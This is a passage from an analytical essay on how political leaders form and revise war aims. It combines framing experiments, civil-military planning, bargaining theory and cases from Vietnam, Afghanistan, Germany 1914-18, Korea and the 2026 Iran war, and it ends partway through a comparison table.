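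Vis and Stolwijk's *In ‘A League of Their Own?’* compares students with a little over 200 elected councillors from 27 of the larger Dutch municipalities. When a choice about money was described as a loss instead of a gain, councillors were 17 percentage points more likely to gamble, and students 33 points more likely. Vis and Stolwijk also asked how a town should deal with people causing a nuisance, offering extra police or a mixture of city watchmen and volunteers. Some participants saw a third option, watchmen alone, which was meant to make the mixture look better. It had no such effect on either group. This is the most encouraging evidence that politicians' rankings stay the same when options are added, though Vis and Stolwijk acknowledge that their test may have been too blunt to detect the effect. The councillors did worse when they had to name an amount. They set aside about as much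 money for 23 troublemakers as for 53, even though they agreed afterwards that the budgets should differ, while the students gave more for 53.

Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) pooled 162 comparisons from 26 studies that gave the same experiment to ordinary people and to politicians, officials or officers. After a correction for the number of tests, the two groups reacted differently in only 12 percent of the comparisons. Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of 5,741 American leaders with those of 20,479 members of the public between 1975 and 2018, and found that much of the disagreement disappeared once he accounted for leaders being older, better educated and more often male.

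Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed Kertzer's figures but doubted how much they prove. Most of the experiments had little effect on either group, and two groups that don't respond to a treatment will look alike. The groups differed in 43 percent of the cases where a treatment affected the public, and in 63 percent of those where it affected elites. Those percentages are probably too high. Elite samples are small, and chance often inflates the effects that reach statistical significance in small samples, which makes them look larger than the public's. This doubt matters less for framing, because both groups clearly reacted to it. More recently, Bram ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found all three groups about equally willing to entrench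 their own party's power.

None of these participants was deciding on a war. A legislator in a survey spends a few minutes alone on an invented case and casts one imaginary vote. A president in a crisis has advisers, several meetings, and the power to demand other options. Advisers might protect a president from clumsy wording, since one of them is likely to restate the choice in the opposite terms. They might also make things worse if they have all read the same briefing paper. Experiments on officials come closer to a president's situation. Peez studied 253 US executive staffers and their views on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and *Public and Expert Preferences in Survey Experiments in Foreign Policy* compares the American public with foreign policy professionals. But these staffers and professionals mostly prepare options for somebody else to choose from.

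The method is also limited because the experimenter defines the outcomes in advance, such as 200 people saved or a centre in two years, and the politician only has to rank them. A leader at the start of a war may not have listed the outcomes yet. Evidence on whether leaders have done so has to come from studying them in office.

### Officers want objectives and presidents want options

Janine Davidson, a former Pentagon planning official, argued in *Civil-Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making* (2013) that presidents and generals quarrel over the use of force because each side has learned to work in a different order. She blamed military culture and planning routines, where others had blamed personalities. *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, 2016) describes the mechanism in more detail, drawing on interviews with former officials.

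Under American military doctrine, the president first states what the force is to achieve and what the situation should look like at the end. Planners then work out the troops, transport and supplies, and test the plan in wargames, which takes weeks or months. Time is usually short, so they develop one preferred course of action thoroughly and add a larger and a smaller variant in less detail. Presidents tend to expect several quite different options, quickly, as the start of a conversation. They hesitate to name an end state before they know what each option would cost and how likely it is to work. Davidson and her colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma. Gen. Martin Dempsey, who as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was the president's senior military adviser, said that politicians are "hard-wired to ask for options first" and work back from them to a goal, while soldiers do the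 opposite.

The Syrian civil war shows how long civilian leaders and military planners can wait for each other. The Pentagon began emergency planning in March 2011. The White House never formally said it intended to intervene, so planners kept drafting for two years while the war made one plan after another obsolete. In the 25th month, Dempsey sent Senator Carl Levin a public letter describing five military options, each with its own costs, risks and end state. Davidson and her colleagues admire the letter as the short, clear document that civilians had been waiting for. But because each option had its own end state, Dempsey's staff had also drawn up five possible war aims for the politicians to consider.

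Some military writers think leaders should set their objectives before they see options. Vego (2025), in *Determining Political Objectives*, argues that the use of force must rest on clear political objectives, because officers can't produce sensible options without them. He praises Colin Powell, who in August 1990 refused to give the defense secretary options on Kuwait until he knew the objective, and criticises President Truman for leaving Gen. Douglas MacArthur without one after China entered the Korean War. Vego is advising leaders on how to behave, but both examples fit Davidson's account of how they do behave, since the officers had to ask for an objective.

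A request for options doesn't prove that a president has no aims, however. In the model of President Sorel, a leader with perfectly settled values would also ask for options first, since she needs the odds and the costs before she can choose. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* makes the stronger claim that political leaders need this information before they can judge "whether to use force and to what end". If the end depends on the briefing, the briefing helps shape the leader's aims as well as her estimate of the odds. The records of two American decisions are detailed enough to show whether this happened.

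### Vietnam, November 1964

On 1 November 1964, two days before the US presidential election, Viet Cong guerrillas shelled the American air base at Bien Hoa in South Vietnam. President Johnson did not retaliate. Instead, his administration set up a working group under William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, to review its whole Vietnam policy. The State Department's *Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December 7* collects the group's papers, and the Pentagon's secret history of the war covers the same weeks in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c*.

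The group reduced the choice to three options. Option A was to carry on as before, with reprisals for attacks like the one on Bien Hoa. Option B was a heavy bombing campaign against North Vietnam that would start quickly and continue until the government in Hanoi gave up the war in the South. Option C, which the drafters nicknamed "progressive squeeze-and-talk", would also put military pressure on the North, but in stages and with an offer of talks, so that Washington could speed up, slow down or stop.

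The three options were a small selection from what officials had been considering. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a paper written in October lists five courses. One was to continue present programmes "but wink at intra-Vietnam negotiations", meaning that the Americans would look the other way while the Vietnamese made their own settlement. Another was for the United States to open negotiations itself. The paper came before the working group on 7 November, but neither course became one of the three lettered options, so in choosing among them Johnson did not have to say what he thought of a quiet deal between the Vietnamese.

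The group did discuss what the United States would settle for. Bundy's drafts set a fallback beside the official aim of an independent, non-communist South Vietnam. If the South could not be saved, America should at least hold on long enough to strengthen the rest of Asia, and should lose in a way that did the least damage to its standing as a protector. Planners need this kind of ranking of second-best outcomes but seldom get one. The paper that went to Johnson at the start of December left it out and declared American objectives unchanged. In the CIA's critique of the drafts, *Comment on the (Bundy) Vietnam Working Group Papers*, Ford (1964) was even vaguer about ends. He agreed that new action was necessary if the United States was to have a chance of "at least reasonably acceptable objectives", which could describe many settlements. His memorandum, dated 21 November, already referred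 to "the recommended Option C".

Johnson saw little of this planning as it happened. Thomson (1964), a White House aide, noted in *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House* that the secretary of state promised to send the planning papers to Texas while Johnson was there. On 1 December Johnson approved a first phase of about 30 days that was close to Option A, with some added bombing in Laos. He accepted a second phase, close to Option C, only in principle, and wanted a steadier government in Saigon first.

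The official objective stayed the same throughout these weeks, so on paper the options served an aim that already existed. But the three options differed in how much the United States would sacrifice for that aim and how soon it might stop, and those differences amount to different preferences over outcomes. Johnson didn't resolve them. He may have known what he wanted and been keeping his options open, and his private doubts suggest that he was weighing more than the papers covered. The group's records can't show whether he knew, because they consist almost entirely of what his advisers thought he should want.

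US officials kept returning to the option of bombing North Vietnam, but their reasons for it changed. A 1969 State Department study, published by the National Security Archive, traces those reasons. In March 1964 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, rejected the argument that air strikes on the North would have good political effects in Saigon. Eleven months later a White House memorandum again proposed the strikes, now as a last resort, and put the chance of satisfactory results at anywhere between 25 and 75 percent. It also gave what the study counts as a fourth rationale, that if South Vietnam fell anyway, the failure of the bombing would add little to the damage. Officials may have aimed throughout to avoid defeat and changed their minds only about how bombing might help. But an observer who tried to infer the purpose of the bombing from the arguments made for it would have found different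 purposes at different times.

### Afghanistan, autumn 2009

When President Obama took office in 2009, American troops were already fighting in Afghanistan. In March he announced that his goal in Afghanistan and Pakistan was to disrupt, dismantle and defeat al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. He also sent 21,000 more troops. He had not said precisely what should happen to the Taliban, the Afghan movement that had once sheltered al-Qaeda and was now fighting the government in Kabul.

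Obama's officials set a war aim for him in Afghanistan without quite noticing. Bob Woodward describes in *Obama's Wars* (2010) how Gen. Stanley McChrystal, the new commander there, showed the president's advisers a slide in October 2009 that gave his mission as defeating the Taliban and securing the population. Some of them wondered where he had got this. The White House's own plan for carrying out its March strategy had told the military to defeat the insurgency, and McChrystal had taken the instruction literally and worked out how many troops it would need.

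According to Davidson and her colleagues, the military then offered Obama three options. An extra 20,000 troops would concentrate on fighting terrorists, 40,000 would protect the population and build up the Afghan government, and 85,000 would do the same on a larger scale. Nobody thought the largest figure was politically possible, and the senior officers quickly united behind 40,000. The options resembled those in the camera experiment, in which adding an expensive model made the middle one more popular. Obama told the joint chiefs, "I have one option that was framed as three options," and asked for three real ones.

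During these weeks the aim toward the Taliban shrank. Officials debated whether to "defeat" or merely "degrade" it, and Woodward reports that a budget estimate of about $889 billion over ten years for the military's preferred plan weighed heavily on Obama. By the time he announced his decision on 1 December, the aim was to reverse the Taliban's momentum and stop it from overthrowing the government, and it had become acceptable for the Taliban to survive in the countryside. He sent 30,000 troops, a figure that Robert Gates, the defense secretary, had suggested as a compromise, and said that they would start to come home after 18 months. When the Pentagon kept asking for clarifications, he spent a day dictating a five-page order that set out exactly what he had decided.

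Obama seems to have started with a firm aim about al-Qaeda and formed his aim about the Taliban while comparing troop numbers. Nobody can point to a view he held before October on whether a weakened Taliban was good enough, and the people who worked for him had guessed wrong. The aim about the Taliban mattered more to a planner, because the size of the force depended on it. One could also argue that his aims never changed. On this reading, he wanted to stop al-Qaeda from attacking the United States, cared about the Taliban only so far as it helped al-Qaeda, and cut back the campaign when he learned its cost. His speeches of March and December support this. On either reading, a system that had to start work in July would have found "defeat the insurgency" in an official document and planned accordingly, as McChrystal did.

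### Choosing ends and means together

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials work out their values by comparing policies, so they choose a policy and an objective at the same time. Textbooks recommend that officials first clarify their values and then look for the policy that serves them best. Lindblom thought this was impossible on complicated questions, because people disagree about values and can't rank them in the abstract. In practice, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. If two policies differ only in that one offers a little more security and the other a little more money, an official needs to decide only whether that much security is worth that much money. Lindblom added that people can agree on a policy while disagreeing about its purpose, so an observer can learn little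 about anybody's aim from their agreement on a plan.

Lindblom's account describes the argument over 20,000 or 40,000 troops rather well, but it fits war less well than the domestic policies he mostly discussed. His method depends on small steps, so that officials can correct a mistake at the next one. Option C was an attempt to wage war this way, with a new decision after each increase in pressure. But the enemy also acts, and soldiers' deaths and allies' commitments change the next decision in ways that a small adjustment to a housing budget does not.

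James March, who studied how organisations make decisions, argued in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (1978) that a rational choice requires two guesses, one about what an action will lead to and one about how the chooser will feel about the result. Researchers had closely studied people's limits in making the first guess but had largely ignored the second. March thought that real preferences are often vague and contradictory, and that they change, partly because of what people do. He did not see all this as a fault to be corrected, because people who insist on a clear goal too early may be constrained by it later, when they know better. He and two colleagues had earlier described organisations in which people start with a solution and look for problems it might solve. The bombing of North Vietnam, which was justified by a succession of reasons, looks very like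 an example.

Strategy means using force to bring about a political result that somebody has in mind, so if aims form in the act of choosing, it is unclear what strategy could be. Richard Betts's *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000) answers ten arguments that it is. Sceptics hold, for example, that leaders' minds are too limited and biased to match means to ends, that military organisations pursue their own routines instead of the government's purposes, and that democracies can't keep to a consistent aim. They also argue that compromise ruins strategy, because a compromise between two coherent plans may have the advantages of neither.

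Betts accepted that these obstacles are real and that strategies often fail because of them, and he thought it a mistake to assume that strategy must be possible because it is necessary. He mostly disputed how severe the obstacles are. He argued that biased leaders can still do better than chance, and that organisations can correct some of the errors of individuals. War is unpredictable, but some plans are still better than others. A compromise is sometimes the best option available, but leaders should ask whether it can work, not just whether their advisers can agree on it. He advised leaders to use force sparingly and to prefer simple plans, because less can go wrong between the purpose and the result.

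These replies are a stronger defense of strategy than of stable aims. Betts showed that governments can sometimes use force to serve a purpose. This can be true even if a president chose the purpose only days earlier, as long as it then holds for long enough to guide the fighting.

### What leaders bring with them

Presidents come to these meetings with existing views, and the best evidence for this is research on the beliefs they held before taking office. In *Leaders at War* (2011), Elizabeth Saunders divided leaders by where they think threats come from. Some believe a foreign state is dangerous because of how it is governed at home, while others look only at how it behaves abroad. She expected the first group to use military interventions to remake other countries' institutions, and the second to fight the aggression and leave the institutions alone. To avoid inferring these beliefs from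 the wars themselves, she used evidence from the years before each man became president.

Kennedy and Johnson are useful to compare because they dealt with the same war and had largely the same advisers. Kennedy had long thought that bad government and poverty helped communism spread, and his Vietnam policy emphasised reform, village security and fighting guerrillas. Johnson cared more about aggression from outside, and his war became a conventional one with the North as its main target. The comparison is imperfect because South Vietnam was much closer to collapse by 1965 and Kennedy never had to decide whether to send an army. Even so, Saunders found that their outlooks differed well before the crisis, which is difficult to explain if leaders' aims come entirely from the options they are shown.

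Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Who Fights for Reputation* (2018) found another lasting trait, self-monitoring, which is how much people adjust their behaviour to the impression they make. She expects people who do this a lot to care more about appearing resolute, and to be more willing to fight for that reason alone. She tested the idea by surveying the American and Israeli public, asking historians to rate past presidents, and reading the archives on Carter, whom she classed as low in the trait, and on Reagan and Clinton, whom she classed as high. If she is right, looking firm is part of the outcome some leaders want, and a system that counted only territory and casualties would misjudge them. The fallback aim in Bundy's drafts, losing with as little damage as possible to America's standing, would appeal much more to such a leader.

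Political psychologists also measure leaders' beliefs from their speeches, a method known as operational code analysis. The usual version has a computer pick out verbs and sort them by who is acting and whether the action is friendly or hostile. Suppose President Sorel's speeches contain 60 verbs about what other people and countries do, 15 of them friendly ("offered", "praised") and 45 hostile ("threatened", "shelled"). The score for how friendly she thinks the political world is equals the friendly share minus the hostile share:

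$$\frac{15}{60} - \frac{45}{60} = -0.5$$

The scale runs from −1 to 1, so her score means she sees the world as rather hostile. The same calculation on the verbs she uses about her own side shows whether she thinks cooperation or conflict gets results. Other scores capture how predictable she thinks politics is and how much control she thinks she has over events.

Jonathan Renshon used the method on George W. Bush in *Stability and Change in Belief Systems* (2008), comparing speeches from different stages of his career. He found that the attacks of September 2001 changed some of Bush's beliefs, in particular by making him see the world as more hostile. So even these general beliefs can shift after a great shock, though such shocks are rare. The beliefs the computer measures may also not be the president's own, since speechwriters choose many of a president's verbs. And a speech that prepares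 the public for war will contain hostile verbs whatever the speaker privately expects.

These dispositions narrow what a leader will want, but they probably don't fix an aim in a particular war. Someone who knew Saunders's work could have told the working group in November 1964 that Johnson would lean toward pressure on the North and away from a long effort to reform the South. That prediction favours B and C over A, but it doesn't help to choose between B and C or show how bad a settlement Johnson would sign. It also fits a little poorly with his insistence that Saigon put its own affairs in order before the bombing started. Seeing the world as hostile fits Sorel's March offensive, but it also fits her June ceasefire if she thinks hostile rebels are best kept behind a line.

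A leader's dispositions are the best guide to his war aims when his beliefs specify what he wants to gain. Vego, who wants objectives settled first, gives two examples. Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 to control Korea and remove the Russians from Manchuria, aims that he calls simple and long established. Hitler's wish for "living space" in the east followed from views about race and struggle that he held long before his generals planned an invasion of the Soviet Union. A planner who had read such leaders' earlier statements would have known a good deal about what they wanted before any military options were drawn up. Johnson and Obama had no comparable stake in particular territory. Each could have told a planner in general terms what he feared, but officials asked how much of South Vietnam or the Afghan countryside he could bear to lose only when they also presented a number of troops,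 if they asked at all.

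## Why do war aims change during a war?

President Obama cut back his aim toward the Taliban while he was comparing troop numbers. Over a whole war, a leader's demands can change much more, in either direction. Leaders may want the same things throughout but revise their estimate of what they can get. They may come to fear for their own future, so that a peace they could once have survived looks too dangerous to sign. Or the war may give them aims that nobody held before it. President Sorel's switch from an offensive to a ceasefire, which had four possible causes, is a smaller example of the same problem.

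If only leaders' beliefs change, a planning system can work out their new demands from the new odds. If leaders are protecting themselves, it also has to know what a bad peace would do to them at home. If the war has produced a new aim, no prewar document contains it, and somebody has to ask the leaders again.

### Demands that follow the odds

Many political scientists treat war as a violent form of bargaining, and Fearon set out the standard model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose Sorel and the rebels are fighting over a province, and count the whole province as worth 1 to each side. Let *p* be the share that Sorel expects to end up with if she fights on, and *c* what further fighting will cost her, measured on the same scale. She will sign a settlement only if it gives her at least as much as she expects from fighting, so the least she will accept is

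$$x_{\min} = p - c$$

Suppose a leader expects to end up with half the province if she fights on, and the losses from fighting would be as bad for her as losing 0.1 of it. She will then accept any share from 0.4 upwards. If her army cuts the rebels' supply road and her expected share rises to 0.8, she will turn down anything below 0.7. She still values every part of the province exactly as before, though a reporter comparing her speeches would conclude that she wants more of it. If the rebels retake the road, the least she will accept should drop back to 0.4.

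The rebels make the same calculation. If more fighting would set them back 0.1 too, the most they will leave Sorel is *p* + 0.1, which is 0.6 before the road falls and 0.9 afterwards. As long as both sides agree about *p*, there are settlements that both prefer to more fighting. If they disagree, there may be none. If Sorel puts her expected share at 0.8 and the rebels still put it at 0.5, she demands at least 0.7 and they offer at most 0.6. Each battle gives both sides a better idea of who is stronger, and the war can end once their estimates are close enough.

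This model predicts that a side's demands should rise after victories and fall after defeats, while the enemy's demands should move the opposite way. Of the war's losses, only those still to come should count. If Sorel expects the rest of the war to cause losses of 0.3 instead of 0.1, her minimum falls by 0.2. Soldiers who have already died don't affect her minimum, because no settlement can bring them back.

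Fearon also described a complication that makes the model harder to refute: a leader may not trust the enemy to keep a settlement. If Sorel expects the rebels to rearm and attack in two years, a settlement that gives her 0.7 of the province is worth less to her, so she may hold out for their complete removal even though her odds haven't improved. Analysts could explain almost any increase in demands by assuming distrust, so this explanation is credible only when there is separate evidence that the leader feared a broken peace.

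### Leaders who can't survive a bad peace

In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) accepts that wars go on until the two sides agree about how more fighting would probably turn out. He adds that leaders also consider what will happen to them personally when the war ends, which depends on the kind of government they lead.

In an invented example, a leader who is losing a war has one chance in five of turning it around. If the attempt fails, the country collapses, and any leader of a collapsed country faces prison, exile or death. On a scale of the leader's own fortunes, keeping office counts as 0, losing it peacefully as −30, and prison, exile or death as −100. Fighting on is therefore worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (−100) = −80. A democratic leader who signs a poor peace loses the next election, at −30, and so prefers to sign. A dictator with an effective police force may keep office after a poor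 peace, and also signs. In Goemans's mixed regimes, which lie between the two, several groups compete for power but much of the population has no access to it. If a poor peace there brings the leader the same −100 as a collapse, the leader does better by fighting on, a choice Goemans examines as a "gamble for resurrection".

The same fear can lead rulers to demand more even as their prospects worsen. Rulers who have asked people excluded from power for great sacrifices need a victory large enough to compensate them, and the compensation grows with every month of war. Soldiers' deaths therefore raise the next demand, whereas in the bargaining model they have no effect on it.

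In this account, the leader's deepest preference, to survive, stays the same, and land becomes a means to it. Frieden would call the demand for land a strategy, and the leader's fate is a constraint, like Sorel's approaching election. A planning system that took the territorial demand at face value would misjudge what might persuade the leader to stop, because an offer of safe exile could do more than one of land.

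Goemans supports the argument with statistics and with case studies of Germany, Britain, France and Russia in the First World War. Comparing governments in the same war holds many conditions constant, but it means he examines only four cases in detail. Germany matters most because it is the clearest example of a government that raised its demands while losing.

### Aims that begin in the war

A war can also give leaders new aims over things that were not in dispute before it. The enemy may seize or close something that had been safe, a sudden victory may make possible an outcome that nobody had considered, and the fighting raises new questions, such as what to do with prisoners. If aims change this way, new demands should follow particular events rather than the overall course of victories and defeats, and they should not appear in documents written before the war.

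A new aim doesn't always reflect a new preference. Suppose the rebels blow up a bridge and Sorel announces that she will fight until they let her rebuild it. Her earlier statements didn't mention the bridge because she had no reason to while it was standing, but she may always have valued it. A list of war aims leaves out nearly everything a leader already has, so a system that learned her values from the list would give the bridge no weight until it was gone. The more interesting case is a leader who would have had no answer if asked beforehand.

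### Germany, 1914 to 1918

In August 1914 the German government thought it was fighting off an encirclement and had no coherent war aims, according to *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Germany)* (2017), an article in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Business leaders, politicians and the radical nationalists of the Pan-German League formed aims sooner. Encouraged by early victories, they sent officials memoranda demanding more and more territory. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, banned public discussion of war aims, partly to avoid alarming neutral countries and German workers.

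On 9 September 1914, at the height of the Battle of the Marne, Bethmann-Hollweg drew up a programme of war aims. Belgium would become a kind of vassal state, and a customs union would make France economically dependent and tie much of central Europe to Germany. Germany would also gain an empire in central Africa, though the programme gave no details. Its plans for Russia were also vague, perhaps because victory seemed near only in the west.

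Historians have argued about this programme since 1961, when Fritz Fischer made it central to *Griff nach der Weltmacht* ("Grasping at World Power"). He held that it recorded ambitions that Germany's elites had brought into the war and kept until 1918. In a later book he traced the decision for war to a meeting between the Kaiser and his military chiefs in December 1912. If Fischer was right, German aims hardly changed, and were written down in the programme once they looked attainable. His opponents, led at first by Gerhard Ritter, saw the programme as a hasty draft for a peace that seemed weeks away. 1914-1918-online reports that current research often treats it as a loose collection of demands from different groups.

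Fischer's main document dates from more than a month after the war began, when victory was in sight. The bargaining model would predict an ambitious list of aims at that moment, whether or not anyone had planned those aims beforehand. Showing that the aims came first requires evidence from before August 1914, of the kind that Saunders gathered on presidents. There is plenty of such evidence for a general German wish for power in Europe, but much less for a government plan to make Belgium a vassal.

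What happened next fits poorly with the idea that leaders' demands follow their odds of winning. The German retreat from the Marne began on the same date the programme bears. The chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, wanted to tell the public how badly things stood, but Bethmann-Hollweg refused. The chancellor was already moving toward much smaller aims in private, as the model would predict, yet public demands grew. In June 1915, 1,347 prominent people signed a petition for annexations, and even the counter-petition accepted that Germany would need some. When Germany and Austria offered peace late in 1916, they still required control over Belgium and French ore deposits, and their enemies predictably refused.

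Goemans's account fits the gap between what Bethmann-Hollweg thought possible and what he was willing to ask for. The chancellor feared that after so many deaths Germans would not accept a peace without a reward, and the Pan-German League was already calling him a slacker. These pressures were milder than the threat of prison or exile in Goemans's model, so the case supports his general argument more firmly than the exact mechanism he proposes.

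German aims also depended on who was in charge. In August 1916 Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff replaced Falkenhayn. Bethmann-Hollweg hoped that their prestige would help him negotiate a peace, but their appointment strengthened the annexationists instead. None of the three explanations covers this kind of change, in which a country's aims shift without anyone changing their mind. Software that tracked "Germany's aims" as one quantity would have recorded this shift in power as a change in preferences.

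Politicians sometimes changed their own demands. Matthias Erzberger, a Catholic politician who had asked for large annexations in 1914, was urging a negotiated peace by the summer of 1917, and the German parliament passed a resolution for one in July. That autumn the civilian leaders, and probably the Kaiser, were willing to consider returning to the old borders in the west and taking their gains from Russia. Then the Bolsheviks took power in Russia and sued for peace. German strategists responded with the largest plans of the war, for a German-ruled area from the Bay of Biscay to the Urals. This time the demands grew as Germany's prospects improved. The Pan-German League had wanted land in the east since 1914, and Russia's defeat made that goal look practical. By August 1918 the Allies' superiority had ended these plans.

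### Korea, 1950 and 1951

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. Four days later Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, said that America was fighting only to restore South Korea to its position before the invasion, with a border at the 38th parallel. On 15 September American troops landed at Inchon, far behind the North Korean front, and the invading army collapsed. On 7 October the United Nations General Assembly called for a unified Korea with an elected government, and American forces pushed north toward the Yalu River, the border with China. In late November Chinese armies attacked in force and drove them back, and in January 1951 Seoul fell. By May President Truman was seeking an armistice near the old border, and talks opened on 10 July.

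Wollenman (2019), in *Policy and the Military Operational Artist*, a study for the US Army, divides Truman's Korean War policy into the same rounds, from restoring the 38th parallel to unifying Korea to negotiating a settlement. This almost exactly matches the Sorel example, in which the demand rises from 0.4 to 0.7 when prospects improve and returns to 0.4 when they collapse.

There is also good evidence that American officials wanted a unified, non-communist Korea before they had the opportunity to create one by force. The General Assembly had called for elections throughout Korea as early as 1947, with American backing. In July 1950, State Department officials were arguing for an advance beyond the 38th parallel while their army was still retreating. On 11 September, four days before the Inchon landing, Truman approved a paper allowing such an advance, provided that China and the Soviet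 Union stayed out. Officials were already preparing to pursue unification once the likely losses and risks were low enough, so the victory at Inchon did not give them the aim.

The policy that Truman approved in May 1951 kept a unified Korea as a political goal but no longer as a purpose of the fighting, so the United States did not simply return to its aim of June 1950. Truman's preference over outcomes could have stayed the same through all three rounds while the war aim changed twice. Someone who read only the military orders would have inferred that he stopped wanting unification.

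Gen. Douglas MacArthur, who commanded UN forces in Korea, kept pressing for a wider fight against China after Truman had decided against it, and Truman dismissed him in April 1951. Wollenman uses the quarrel to show how a strategy can fail when military and political aims diverge. He follows the military theorist Stephen Lauer, who describes a loop in which officers and politicians have to keep comparing their aims. When they stop, the political aim changes but the military one does not. A planning system still working from the orders of October 1950 would have been pursuing an outdated aim, as MacArthur's headquarters was, but there would have been no quarrel to draw attention to the problem.

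From early 1952, Truman refused to return Chinese and North Korean prisoners who did not want to go home. He could not have had this aim when the Korean War began in June 1950, because there were no prisoners yet. The dispute helped to prolong the war until July 1953, long after both sides had broadly settled where the armistice line would run. Truman may have been applying an older principle about refugees from communism, but nobody could have predicted from that principle that he would accept another year of war for it.

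### Iran, 2026

On 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, President Trump gave four objectives: to destroy Iran's missiles and its capacity to make them, destroy its navy, make sure it never got a nuclear weapon, and stop it from arming and funding groups abroad. He expected the campaign to take four or five weeks. *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes his statement of these objectives and five later statements.

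Other lists soon appeared. Newsday (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, generally gave three objectives, while the president's staff gave four. On 20 March Trump posted five. He listed Iran's arms industry separately, added the air force to the entry on the navy, and included the protection of allies such as Israel and Saudi Arabia. The list no longer included the groups that Iran supports abroad, though the White House insisted that acting against them was still a key goal.

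The administration denies that its aims shifted. IANS's *White House rebuts claims of shifting Iran war aims* reported that by 13 March the administration had released a compilation of remarks by Trump and his officials to support its denial. Two White House documents make the same case. *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) calls the objectives "unchanged, unambiguous, and consistent", and *President Trump's Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026) repeated the same four in April. The denial has some merit. Some of the differences between the lists reflect only how the aims were grouped, since the Pentagon counted missile factories under missiles. Scribner, who thinks that Trump's plan for ending the war kept changing, agrees that Trump never stopped insisting that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon.

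But most of the aims that stayed constant are military tasks, such as sinking Iran's navy, and they don't settle what Iran should be like afterwards. Kyiv Post's *Trump Lays Out 'Clear' Aims for Iran Strikes* made this point in the first days of the war, when Trump had not said what success in Tehran would look like. He urged Iranians to take over their government, but regime change was never an official objective. On 24 March, after strikes had killed the supreme leader and many of his colleagues, Trump said the new leaders were very different people and called this regime change.

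Even the nuclear aim allowed for different outcomes. In late May Trump said that the United States would retrieve Iran's roughly 440 kilograms of enriched uranium, in coordination with Iran, and destroy it. *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war* (Price, 2026) describes the memorandum that the two countries signed on 17 June, which called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched stockpile and left much of the rest to later talks. Both plans serve the aim of keeping Iran from having the bomb. A planner would still need to know whether Trump thought dilution was good enough, which the official list of aims didn't specify.

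The Strait of Hormuz is harder to reconcile with constant aims because it was open before the war. About a fifth of the world's oil passed through it freely, but Iran largely closed it once the war had started, and fuel prices rose.

| Date in 2026 | Trump's position on the war | The Strait of Hormuz |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Four objectives | Not among them |
| 20 March | Five objectives | Other countries should guard it |
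| 7 April | Military objectives met and exceeded | Iran must reopen it in return for a two-week halt to planned bombing |
| 17 June | Memorandum achieves everything he set out to do | The memorandum provides for its reopening |
| 19 August | "Economic warfare" against Iran | Reopening it is now a prime goal |
| 9 November | War "militarily" over, nuclear settlement still to come | US blockade of Iranian ports continues |

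In his post of 20 March, Trump wrote that the United States did not use the Strait of Hormuz and that the countries that did would have to police it. Three days later he extended a deadline for Iran to reopen it or face attacks on its power plants. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that in April he suspended planned bombing on condition that the strait reopened, and that American forces then prepared to block traffic to Iranian ports. The June memorandum collapsed within weeks. By 9 July, according to Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (2026), the war had become an open-ended fight over the strait.

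The fight has gone back and forth since. In September, Associated Press' *The US has made progress in reopening the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that the United States had weakened Iran's control of the strait and nearly shut down Iran's own exports, but that the war was far from over. On 9 November, Trump said that the military side was effectively finished and that further strikes were probably unnecessary. Two days later, he said in a speech that America had won, and also that it must have a total victory, "Not a 93% victory" (Hagestrom, *Trump defends Iran war during Veterans Day address*, 2026).

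By early December, fighting in the strait was at its highest level since the summer. The Jerusalem Post's *Strait of Hormuz fighting hits highest level since summer* reports that, according to US officials, at least 15 commercial ships had been hit since mid-November while trying to leave under American protection. Adm. Cooper said that more than 4,000 vessels had passed safely under that protection in recent months and that the main lanes were free of mines. Iran had vowed to keep the strait closed and break the American blockade.

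Changed beliefs explain some of this record. Talk of a new government in Tehran faded when the old one survived, and a president who had hoped for a short campaign turned to a negotiated deal and then to economic pressure. But the simple bargaining model concerns a single prize, and in Iran the prize changed. The demand to reopen the strait is the best of these examples of an aim that began in the war, because it followed a particular act by the enemy and would have made no sense on 27 February.

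Trump's aim of reopening the strait is weaker evidence for a new preference. He presumably preferred an open strait to a closed one all along, as Sorel did with her bridge. His remark that other countries should guard the strait suggests he had not decided how much it was worth to the United States, and within days he was threatening Iran's power plants over it. He has also suggested that the strait might become American territory, or that America might charge ships a toll. Those would be new ambitions, since they go beyond restoring what the war took away.

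Goemans would expect a democratic leader to quickly leave a war he wasn't winning. Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in early November, after months of high fuel prices, and he then backed away from his threat to resume heavy strikes once the elections had passed, according to Associated Press' *Trump after meeting with Qatari PM says he believes war with Iran* (2026). If only the election had been holding him back, he should have gone ahead with the strikes. But he hadn't left the war either, nine months into a conflict he had expected to last about one month. A defender of Goemans could reply that Trump didn't think he was losing. That may be true, but it shows that we need to know a leader's private estimate of the war before the theory can predict anything.

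### Matching explanations to wars

No war here fits a single explanation from beginning to end, though Korea in its first year comes close.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Where it fits best | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preferences, changed beliefs | Demands rise after victories, fall after defeats, and return to their old level if the odds do | Korea, 1950–51; German plans in the east, 1918; Bethmann-Hollweg's private retreat | German public demands after the Marne; the Strait of Hormuz |
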